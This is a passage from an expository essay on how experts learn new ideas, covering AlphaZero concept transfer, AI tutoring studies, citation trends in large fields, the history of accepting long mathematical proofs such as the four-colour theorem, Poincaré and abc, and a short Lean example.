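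If specialists also learn at similar rates, prior knowledge could still make a large difference to the time they need. Suppose that a proof relies on 50 small ideas, and that any specialist needs eight attempts of ten minutes to learn each new one. Someone who knew none of them would need about 67 hours, while someone who already knew 45 would need less than seven.

However, Carvalho stresses in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that the software created good conditions for learning, with active work and immediate feedback. A new proof doesn't come with practice problems, so a mathematician reading an unfamiliar argument has to invent exercises and often has nobody to mark them. Writing good exercises is part of what Tao calls canonicalization, and an AI that could write them early might save every later reader some time.

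### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether top players could learn ideas that AlphaZero used but people did not (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). Nobody had written these ideas down, so the researchers first had to find them inside the program.

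AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. Before it moves, it explores many possible continuations and picks the best. The researchers compared the numbers along the chosen line of play (z⁺) with those along worse lines from the same position (z⁻). They then looked for a list of weights v, with as many zeros as possible, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a v picks out something that the good line has more of, such as active pieces. To find things that a good line avoids, they reversed the inequality. They called each v a concept.

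Most of these concepts were no use for teaching. The researchers tested them on an earlier version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on the best move less than a fifth of the time. They trained this earlier version on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new ones. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also dropped any concept that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left less than 2% of the original set.

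The pupils were four grandmasters with current or former world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each of three stages:

1. They solved a set of puzzles without help, which gave a baseline.
2. They saw the same puzzles again, together with the continuations that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

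The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and last stages at random, and they never named or explained a concept.

In one early puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of placing a bishop on the square e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. That pawn move weakened the defence of Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen and still stand better. At first the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept, but after studying AlphaZero's play, solved two of four new ones.

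All four players improved. The first solved none of 12 puzzles before the lesson and five afterwards. The second went from four to seven, the third from three to five, and the fourth, who had more puzzles than the others, from six to seven. Together they went from 13 puzzles, about a quarter of the total, to 24, nearly half. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

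Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because it involved only four players. There was no control group that tried the second set of puzzles without first seeing AlphaZero's answers, so the new puzzles may have been easier by chance. The players may also have just learned to look for strange moves, although Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with grandmasters, who do that anyway. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), reports that players often wrote down AlphaZero's move as a possibility and then chose another. One player apparently failed to learn a concept that involved gaining space while behind in material.

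Still, the result is an encouraging sign that people can absorb what machines discover, because people at the top of their field seem to have learned unfamiliar ideas from just a few examples. But preparing those examples took a lot of work, and the researchers had kept only the concepts that a weaker program could learn. They also had an answer key, since a move counted as correct if AlphaZero would have played it. Scientists learning a new theory rarely have such carefully prepared examples or an answer key.

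### Go players after AlphaGo

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in March 2016, and strong programs became widely available over the next few years. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. They measured the quality of each move by using a modern program to estimate how it affected the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human moves had changed little for decades, but it improved after programs surpassed human players. Players also tried new moves more often, and those new moves tended to be better than before.

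In another study, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues analysed about 750,000 moves by professional players and found that the improvement was greatest early in the game. Memory could partly explain this, because openings repeat and a player can copy a program's opening without knowing why it works. Later positions vary too much for that. Neither study had a comparison group of professionals from the same years who lacked access to the programs, but the timing makes it likely that the programs helped.

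Go players had unusually good conditions for learning. They could play a move, see the program's evaluation within seconds and test the lesson in their next game. Even so, the change took years to spread. A biologist trying to learn from an AI's hypothesis may have to wait months for a single experiment.

### When AI assistance helps people learn

Unlike a chess or Go program that comments on a player's move, a chatbot can do the whole task. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects learning among nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with only their notes and textbooks, some with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a tutoring version that gave hints and held back the answers. The ordinary chatbot raised scores on the practice problems by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%.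 Everyone then took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without a chatbot, those who had used the ordinary one scored 17% lower, and those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same.

So even the better tool more than doubled practice scores without clearly improving what students could do alone. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) got a better result with 194 physics students at Harvard, who learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in an interactive class. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. But their instructors had written full solutions for the tutor in advance, and it took students through them one step at a time. No instructor could write such solutions for a result that no person understands.

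AI assistance can reduce how much professionals learn, too. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the programmers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who left most of the work to the assistant generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it about concepts or made sure they understood its code averaged 65% or more. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

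Chunking may explain much of this pattern. People form chunks by using ideas repeatedly, and someone who hands a task to an AI skips that practice. A tutor that gives only a hint leaves most of the practice to the student. If so, mathematicians should learn more by trying to work out why a lemma needs a certain condition, and then asking an AI, than by asking it for a summary of the proof.

People are also poor judges of how much they have learned. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, volunteers thought they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, but rated their understanding lower after trying to explain step by step how these worked. The Turkish students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think it had harmed their learning. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) argues that AI can strengthen this illusion of understanding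 because its explanations are fluent. It mentions a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, although this doesn't show that one caused the other.

Celik and Al-Hashimi are most concerned about early-career researchers, who may not yet know enough to recognise a bad answer. Experienced specialists have more chunks to draw on and should notice more of the gaps, but the three trials of AI assistance did not include specialists trying to understand a new discovery. The trials also relied on exams and quizzes about material that somebody already understood, and there may be nobody who understands a new AI proof well enough to write a quiz about it.

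## Publication statistics on how fields take up new ideas

A field with ten times as many papers usually also has many more scientists to share the reading, so a large field might absorb new ideas at least as fast as a small one. Citations give a rough way to check this. If large fields took up new ideas faster, new papers should push old ones out of the citation rankings more often.

### Turnover among the most-cited papers

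In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) found that the ranking of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year in subjects that publish more papers. They used 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, across 241 subjects such as oncology and applied physics. For each subject and year, they ranked the 50 papers that new papers in the subject cited most often. They then calculated how closely the ranking matched the following year's, on a scale where 1 means that the order stayed the same and 0 means that one year's order does not help predict the next. The figure was about 0.25 for a subject that published 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that published 100,000.

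Citations were also less evenly spread in large fields. As electrical and electronic engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of the field's citations going to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, while the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to little more than 20%.

New papers were less likely to ever reach the top of a large field than of a small one, and those that did rose quickly instead of gradually. Among papers from 1980 that eventually made the top 0.1% of their field, the typical one took nine years to get there in a field that published 1,000 papers that year, and less than a year in a field that published 100,000. Nine years is what one would expect if people gradually came across the paper in other papers' references.

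Chu and Evans also looked at whether new papers changed a field's direction. If most of the papers that cite a new one don't cite the older work it built on, researchers seem to be treating it as a fresh start. If most cite both, it probably extended the older work. About 49% of papers counted as fresh starts in fields with 1,000 papers a year, but only 13% in fields with 100,000.

Chu and Evans attribute this to overload. Readers and reviewers who are short of time judge a new paper by how it relates to famous ones, so authors cite famous papers to show where their work belongs, and unusual ideas have trouble getting published or read. New ideas also compete with each other. Chu and Evans compare a field to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly, one can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall too fast, many small slides interfere with each other and none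 spreads far.

The citing habits of experienced authors fit this explanation. Chu and Evans followed individual authors in electrical engineering in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. When the field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%, so the change did not come only from newcomers who had learned a fixed reading list as students.

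However, large fields also tend to be older, and their rankings may settle with age. When Chu and Evans compared each subject with itself over time and allowed for the calendar year, a tenfold increase in papers raised the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add about 0.18, little more than a third of the raw difference of 0.49. Some of that increase may also be due to chance, because in a small subject only a few citations may separate the tenth paper on the list from the thirtieth, and the order can change without anyone changing their mind about either. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) called the overload hypothesis plausible, but Chu and Evans accept that their data cannot rule out other causes.

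### What citations leave out

Citations measure attention, not understanding, so a field could absorb many new ideas without any change in its most-cited papers. Chu and Evans give the example of molecular biology, where the most-cited paper every year since 1982 has been a 1976 paper describing how to measure the amount of protein in a sample with a dye. Biologists cite it because they use the method, which they can do without knowing the chemistry. Chu and Evans admit that it would be hard to argue that molecular biology has made no progress in that time.

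Ideas that everyone has absorbed may also stop attracting citations, because people learn them from textbooks. A paper can therefore fall in the citation rankings either because its field has forgotten it or because its ideas have become so standard that nobody needs the original.

Academics also read many articles that they never cite. In a 2012 survey at five US universities, respondents had cited or planned to cite 43% of the articles they read.

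### How much scientists read

That survey continued a series that goes back to 1977. Tenopir, King and colleagues (2015), in *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use*, asked how many articles people had read in the past month, counting only those where they went beyond the abstract, and how long they had spent on the latest one. *Seeking, Reading, and Use of Scholarly Articles* (2019) put similar questions to researchers in many countries. Multiplying the averages gives a rough number of hours per year:

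| Survey | Articles a year | Minutes per article | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1977 | 150 | 48 | 120 |
| US, 2005 | 281 | 31 | 145 |
| US, 2012 | 264 | 31 | 136 |
| International, 2018 | 239 | 59 | 234 |

Between 1977 and 2005, American academics nearly doubled the number of articles they read, but their total reading time rose by only about a fifth because they spent less time on each. By 2012 both trends had levelled off. Nature first reported the levelling-off as a decline and then corrected the story, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Scientists Reading Less?* (2014). Tenopir and colleagues suggest that half an hour may be the least time anyone needs to read an article usefully. At the average reading speed of 238 words per minute, a person can read about 7,400 words in 31 minutes, which is enough to go through a fairly typical article once without stopping to think.

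The higher total for 2018 is probably due largely to a minority of heavy readers. The median respondent read ten articles a month, and the median time per article was 30 minutes, which would come to only 60 hours a year. Small differences between years mean little, because people estimated their own reading, fewer than 8% of those invited may have replied in 2012, and the 2018 sample came from a different population. But even the highest average is below the 300 hours that each specialist had for studying new results in the invented field of 200 specialists. The totals also leave out time spent learning from books, talks and colleagues.

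AI may help scientists choose what to read. In a survey by Elsevier, a publisher that sells AI tools, 58% of researchers had used AI for work, up from 37% a year earlier. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* reports that 61% use it to find and summarise new studies.

### Output after authors adopt language models

AI also helps authors write more. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million papers posted before peer review on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law) between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect AI writing, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared its choice of words with the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that looked machine-written. Adopters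 went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted AI.

The increase in output was largest, up to 89%, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, so much of it probably comes from spending less time writing in English. If every author's output rose by 36 to 60% while total reading stayed the same, the average paper would be read 27 to 37% less often.

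The increase may not all be due to AI. Scientists count as adopters only once they have posted a paper, so some may seem to adopt AI just as they enter a productive period. The method also misses people who heavily edit the AI's text. But AI probably did raise output, since *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a separate study of more than 218,000 computer science papers that also found higher output after ChatGPT's release. Kusumegi and colleagues' data end before AI could do much of the research itself, so they mainly reflect faster writing.

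More papers are easier to handle if readers can quickly pick out the good ones, but AI has made complex prose a less reliable sign of quality. Among papers without signs of AI help, those in more complex prose were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers with such signs, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would make it harder for unknown authors to get noticed.

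On the other hand, AI may draw some attention away from the most-cited papers. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. After that, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened 26% more books than visitors from Google, as well as slightly newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted language models also cited work that was about four and a half months newer on average and had 2% fewer citations. These effects are small. The Bing figures are better evidence of wider reading because they record what people opened, whereas an author can cite a paper that an AI suggested without opening it.

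### Whether AI narrows the range of topics

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. About 311,000 of them used AI in the research, mostly older machine learning rather than chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. This gap is much larger than the one Kusumegi and colleagues found, probably because the study compares different people, and ambitious scientists may take up new tools sooner. But the gap persisted among scientists with similar early careers.

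To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used software that represents each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar topics close together. They then measured how wide a region random batches of papers covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers, and AI papers clustered in areas with plenty of data. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, the researchers' preferred remedy is to reward work in areas where data are scarce.

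Science as a whole did not necessarily narrow by 4.63%, because AI papers made up less than 1% of the total. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, would also probably cover less ground than the same number of papers that don't share one.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier paper cited each other 22% less often when the earlier paper used AI. Citations between such papers suggest that researchers are following one another's work. Hao and colleagues call groups with few of these citations "lonely crowds" and think that they produce more overlapping research. However, papers that come out within a few months of each other can hardly cite one another, so the rush of AI papers may explain part of the difference.

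Later studies do not show a general narrowing. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) finds that scientists moved into new areas more often after 2022 than before, and that papers in major fields became more evenly spread over some 3,000 topics. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examines a decade of papers and concludes that research has so far continued along its established trends. These results are compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, since AI papers could cluster together while the rest of science spreads out.

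New combinations of topics may also be less original than they look. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared over a million papers. Those using AI were 16 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for unusual combinations of references, but only 5 points more likely to introduce a new phrase. Ding, Lawson and Shapira point out that a paper applying computer vision to cell biology has to cite both fields, so it will score as novel even if the idea is routine.

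A field can also change topics too fast for researchers to absorb them. *Paper Espresso* (2026) tracked AI papers for 35 months and assigned them 6,673 different topic labels. It found that topics typically faded by half within a month. Some of this turnover may be old topics under new names. But few people can master a new idea in a month, so many researchers probably moved on before they understood it.

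### The papers that nobody took up

Citation counts cannot show whether the papers a field ignores were worth reading. Suppose a field publishes 100,000 papers a year and its members ignore half of them. If all 50,000 are routine, ignoring them saves a lot of time and the field loses little. If 50 of them contain ideas as good as any in the field's most-cited work, the loss could be enormous, but the citation counts would look the same.

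Some good ideas certainly go unnoticed for years. Ding and colleagues note that citation researchers call papers recognised only after a long delay "sleeping beauties". Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on inheritance in peas went largely unnoticed until 1900, even though biologists had far fewer papers to read then. But researchers learn of such cases only when someone eventually finds the paper. To estimate how many good ideas are still overlooked, experts would have to read a random sample of ignored papers closely enough to recognise what everyone else had missed, which would probably take more than half an hour per paper.

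## How long mathematicians took to accept long proofs before AI

Specialists start reading a claimed proof of a famous conjecture within days, so if they take years to accept it, it is usually because the proof is hard to check or understand. Seven long proofs announced between 1976 and 2024 show how long acceptance could take before AI systems began to produce such proofs.

No official body declares a proof accepted. According to Science News' *A theorem in limbo shows that QED is not the last word*, a theorem counts as proved only once its author has persuaded other mathematicians, and for complex proofs this often has to happen in person. The acceptance dates below are therefore approximate, based on when other experts published full accounts of a proof, when doubts died down or when an author won a major prize.

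| Proof | Length | Announced | Published | Accepted | Formal check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem | 139 pages, plus 1,200 hours of computing | 1976 | 1977 | Gradually, by about 1997 | 2005 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Over 10,000 pages | Early 1980s | Mostly 1955–2004 | Early 1980s, but with a gap until 2004 | – |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | About 130 pages | June 1993 | May 1995 | 1994–1995 | 2026 |
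| Kepler conjecture | About 300 pages, plus code | 1998 | 2005–2006 | 2005, with reservations | 2014, published 2017 |
| Poincaré conjecture | About 70 pages | November 2002 to July 2003 | Online only | 2006 | – |
| abc conjecture (claimed) | About 500 pages | August 2012 | 2021 | Still disputed | Begun |
| Geometric Langlands conjecture | Over 800 pages | 2024 | Online, 2024 | By 2025 | – |

A dash means that mathematicians accepted the proof without a formal check. A proof's length poorly predicts how long mathematicians took to accept it. Experts accepted the Langlands proof within about a year but took more than three years to accept the Poincaré conjecture proof, which is less than a tenth as long.

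### Too long for one reader

Length matters most when nobody can read the whole proof. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite groups much as primes are of whole numbers. About 100 authors proved it in several hundred articles. Most of them knew their own part well and trusted colleagues for the rest.

Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated the work, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but nobody had finished the case of the "quasithin" groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed this gap in 2004 with two books totaling about 1,300 pages. By then, mathematicians had been using the theorem for some twenty years without a complete proof. The list turned out to be right, so the results that relied on it still held.

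The mathematician E. B. Davies saw the classification as part of a longer trend. In a passage that the computer scientist Philip Wadler quotes in *two articles on formal computer proof* (2005), Davies writes that in 1875 any sufficiently able mathematician could understand the proof of any existing theorem within a few weeks. By 1975 this was impossible, but every theorem still had some mathematician who fully understood its proof. Davies expected that by 2075 many fields would depend on theorems that nobody fully understands, though the classification may have become such a theorem within a decade of 1975.

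Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon set out to write a shorter "second-generation" proof that would put the whole argument in one place. The first volume came out in 1994 and the tenth in 2023, and the series is still unfinished. Gorenstein died in 1992, and many of the others who knew the original arguments have since died or retired. The stage that Tao calls canonicalization has taken more than forty years in this case, and mathematicians are now hurrying to write the arguments down while somebody still remembers them.

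### Proofs that rely on computers

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by considering the smallest map that would need five colours, if one existed. They showed that this map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 small arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that if it contained any of them, a smaller map would also need five colours, so no such map can exist.

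To test an arrangement, the program goes through the ways of colouring the ring of countries around it. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 essentially different colourings, according to Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, so nobody could repeat the work by hand.

Twenty years after Appel and Haken proved the four color theorem, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues wrote that mathematicians had still not fully accepted the proof. One reason was that it relied on a computer. The other was that even the portion meant for human readers was so complicated that, as far as they knew, nobody had checked all of it. Ulrich Schmidt had checked about 40% of the first of its two parts, and he and others had found errors, which Appel and Haken corrected.

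Haken did not think an isolated error would matter. The computer scientist Richard Lipton recalls in *the four color theorem* (2009) that Haken could nearly always see at a glance whether an arrangement would pass the test, and that he said any that failed would be easy to replace. He was probably right, but other people did not have his ability to judge arrangements, so they had to trust him.

In 1997 Robertson and colleagues published a simpler proof of the four-colour theorem, with 633 arrangements. A year later one of them, Robin Thomas, still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" (Thomas, in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*). The new proof also needed a computer, and the computer scientist Georges Gonthier points out that running a program again does not reveal the programmer's mistakes (Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*). In 2000 Gonthier's group successfully checked part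 of the newer program with a proof assistant, but then wondered whether they had correctly described what the program was supposed to do. The only way to be sure was to formalise the whole theorem, which they finished in 2005.

Formalising the theorem also taught them some mathematics. Because they had to spell out every step, they looked for symmetries and shortcuts to save work, and found what Gonthier calls "new and rather elegant nuggets of mathematics". Writing a formal proof by hand can therefore improve understanding, though checking the finished proof with a kernel does not.

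The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with a long text and three major pieces of code. The *Annals of Mathematics* found twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the calculations and had no energy left to continue. At one day a week each, their effort would be almost ten work-years.

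The journal published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof came out elsewhere in 2006. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) listed errors in the proof. The referees had been right to hesitate, although none of the errors was fatal.

Hales had announced a project to formalise the proof in January 2003, before any of it was in print. It became a large international collaboration after a 2009 conference in Hanoi, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015). The team finished in 2014, and a journal published their paper in 2017. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives the total effort as about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. That is about twice the effort imagined for the referees, but nobody has to repeat it. A computer can recheck the main statement in about five hours, excluding three large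 calculations that take much longer.

### An error that experts could find

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was published less than two years after he announced it, and he spent most of that time repairing it. He presented the proof in three lectures at Cambridge in June 1993. Six referees divided up the manuscript, and one of them, Nicholas Katz, spent the summer emailing Wiles questions. Wiles answered nearly all of them quickly, but one exposed a serious gap. He found a way around it in September 1994 with help from Richard Taylor.

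Few people were qualified to judge Wiles's proof, but they found the gap within months because he had built on methods they knew. According to the science review Inference (2019), number theorists could confidently call even the first, flawed version groundbreaking. People understood the main ideas before anyone had verified the proof, the reverse of what happened with the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. By 1999 other mathematicians had extended Wiles's central result from a large class of elliptic curves to all elliptic curves over the rational numbers.

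Lean did not certify Fermat's Last Theorem until September 2026, when an AI formalised a proof that follows the same broad strategy (Asher, 2026, *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*).

### Explanations by other mathematicians

A short proof can take longer to absorb than a long one if its author leaves out the details. The Poincaré conjecture states that if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without edges can shrink to a point, the space can be stretched and bent into a three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman posted a proof online in three papers between November 2002 and July 2003, but never sent them to a journal. He lectured on the proof in the United States in the spring of 2003 and answered questions, but left others to write out the steps he had skipped or only sketched.

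By the summer of 2006, three pairs of mathematicians had released complete accounts of Perelman's proof: Bruce Kleiner and John Lott, who had begun posting notes in 2003; Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu; and John Morgan and Gang Tian. The published versions total more than 1,100 pages, about sixteen times the length of Perelman's papers. The mathematicians found gaps but could fill them, mostly with Perelman's own methods. Perelman was awarded the Fields Medal in August 2006 and declined it.

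So explaining the proof and checking it were largely the same job. Nobody could be sure that a step worked until somebody had written it out, and whoever wrote it out usually learned why it worked. Having three teams do this separately also helped, because they were unlikely to overlook the same mistake.

The geometric Langlands conjecture is one of a group of conjectures linking number theory with geometry and other parts of mathematics. Dennis Gaitsgory worked on it for more than thirty years and outlined a strategy for a full proof in 2013, according to IHES's *Dennis Gaitsgory awarded the Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics*. The proof appeared in 2024 in five papers totalling more than 800 pages. The mathematics wiki nLab lists nine authors for the second paper alone, probably a sizeable share of the people who could have judged it. Gaitsgory won the Breakthrough Prize in April 2025. The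 small group of experts had known the plan for a decade, which helps explain how they could accept the proof so quickly. But a prize committee doesn't have to read every page, and it is unclear how many people outside the team have read the whole proof.

The subject was much less accessible to people in neighbouring fields. Peter Scholze, who worked on the number-theoretic side of the same programme as a student, recalls that he could not understand what the geometric side was about or why anyone should care (Scholze (2026), in *Geometric Langlands*). In March 2026 he presented the proof at the Séminaire Bourbaki, a long-running Paris seminar where mathematicians explain other people's results. The written version, about fifty pages long, starts with the questions that number theorists originally cared about and shows which of them the new work answers. A number theorist could learn from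 it in days what the proof achieves, though not how to check it.

Scholze also describes how, in 2025, Gaitsgory and Sam Raskin used the proof to get precise answers to some basic questions about function fields, which behave in many ways like the number systems of the original programme. Both had worked on the proof, so their result doesn't show how fast anyone else could extend it.

Explanations of this kind cannot settle every doubt. Joseph Oesterlé gave a talk on the Kepler proof at the same seminar in 1999, when the referees had barely started. Mathematicians could learn the strategy from it, but they still could not know whether Hales's code had mistakes.

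### The dispute over the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. In the sum 3 + 125 = 128, these primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30, much less than 128. According to the conjecture, such sums are rare, in the sense that for any ε > 0, c is greater than d^(1 + ε) in only finitely many cases.

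In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers with a claimed proof, based on a new theory he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. The number theorist Ivan Fesenko started reading at once and found the papers "impossible to understand", as did the specialists whose work was closest to Mochizuki's (Scientific American's *Math Mystery*). They had to learn many new concepts before they could look for mistakes.

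Four years later, Vesselin Dimitrov could follow many of the individual arguments but said that the overall strategy "remains totally elusive for me". Kiran Kedlaya had expected a consensus by about 2017, but after studying the proof further, he thought it would take at least another three years (Scientific American's *Bizarre Proof to Torment Mathematicians for Years to Come*).

Mochizuki's main idea is to compare two copies of the same number system that share multiplication but not addition. He wants to bound the height h of an elliptic curve, which roughly measures the size of the numbers needed to write it down. He argues that multiplying the height by a large number N leaves it unchanged except for a small error C. If N × h is at most h + C, then h is at most C / (N − 1). The abc conjecture follows from bounds of this kind.

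Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing the proof with Mochizuki in Kyoto in March 2018. They concluded that keeping consistent track of how the copies correspond makes the error so large that the inequality is useless. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory by treating separate copies as the same, and he was still arguing against such identifications seven years later (Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*). He was chief editor of the journal that published the papers in 2021, though he took no part in the decision. Their publication changed few mathematicians' minds.

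Some critics blame Mochizuki for not explaining the proof well enough. He turned down invitations to lecture on it abroad. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil argued early on that authors have a duty to convince others, who do not have to try to understand (O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*). Perelman did not travel much more than Mochizuki, but he did not need to, because other experts could reconstruct his argument from familiar methods.

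Mochizuki instead describes a vicious circle in which other mathematicians won't spend months on the theory until they are confident that it is correct, but can't become confident without studying it (Mochizuki (2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*). This seems a fair description of the incentives, whoever is right about the mathematics. Several colleagues did study the theory and wrote surveys or gave lectures on it, but unlike the accounts of Perelman's proof, these did not convince most outside experts.

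Kirti Joshi, who has a related theory, tried to resolve the dispute from a third position. He argues that the many distinct structures IUT needs do exist, but that Mochizuki's papers do not provide a way to exhibit them (Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*). Mochizuki had already rejected Joshi's work. In 2026 experts were still divided over the claimed proof, and some were trying to free the neighbouring subject of anabelian geometry from its association with the conflict (Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*).

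Mochizuki is now trying to formalise IUT in Lean, mainly to communicate its logic. He has divided the work into five stages, and the first covers the step that Scholze and Stix dispute. In April 2026 his group was still early in this stage, and he described its code as "skeletal" and not yet ready for the public. He reports that the code helped mathematicians who knew Lean well but IUT only superficially to follow the final part of the argument. Even a complete first stage would show only that the disputed step follows from an earlier theorem as his group has written it in Lean. Critics could still question that theorem or its translation into Lean.

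### What the famous cases leave out

People remember these proofs partly because they caused trouble, so the proofs make acceptance look slower than it usually is. In April 2013 Yitang Zhang submitted a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and the *Annals* accepted it about five weeks later. By the end of July an online collaboration organised by Tao had reduced the bound to below 5,000, and within a year it was down to 246, largely because of a new method by James Maynard. Specialists could check and improve on Zhang's proof almost immediately because he had adapted tools they already used.

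The same cases can also make mathematicians look more careful than they are. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in a respected journal, and mathematicians believed it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the mistake. Anyone recording acceptance times in 1885 would have counted the proof as a quick success. Heawood still used Kempe's ideas to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken later built on them too.

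Most papers never get that much attention. In December 2026 the computer scientist Noam Zeilberger learned of a faulty step in one of his papers from Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, an experimental collection of research papers that an AI has translated into Lean. The lemma was true and the repair was easy. Zeilberger (2026) suspects that the referees read the passage too quickly because they already believed the statement. We can't tell from a single case how common such errors are, but a harmless error is unlikely to be found unless a person or program checks the paper line by line.

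A list of accepted proofs also leaves out correct work that nobody read. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree. It was nearly complete, but most mathematicians ignored it. Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages in 1824.

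## How computer checking changes the time needed to verify a proof

Computer checking used to take longer than refereeing, but it is now much faster for proofs that AI can formalise. Hales's team needed about 20 work-years to turn the proof of the Kepler conjecture into code that a computer could check. In August 2026, AI agents took eleven days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 26 times as many lines, and anyone with a large enough computer can recheck it in about six hours. People still have to make sure that the computer checked the right statement.

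### How Lean checks a proof

Lean code for a theorem consists of definitions, a statement and a proof. This small example has all three:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + k

theorem double_even (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) := ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines an even number as one that equals k + k for some natural number k. The second line, up to `:=`, states that n + n is even for every natural number n. The proof, in angle brackets, supplies n as the value of k and then `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself.

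Lean treats a statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as a term of that type. The kernel checks a proof by confirming that the term has the type given in the statement. In the example it does the following:

1. It replaces `IsEven (n + n)` with the definition, so the goal becomes "there is a k with n + n = k + k".
2. It confirms that n is a natural number and puts it in place of k, which leaves n + n = n + n.
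3. It confirms that `rfl` proves this, because the two sides are the same.

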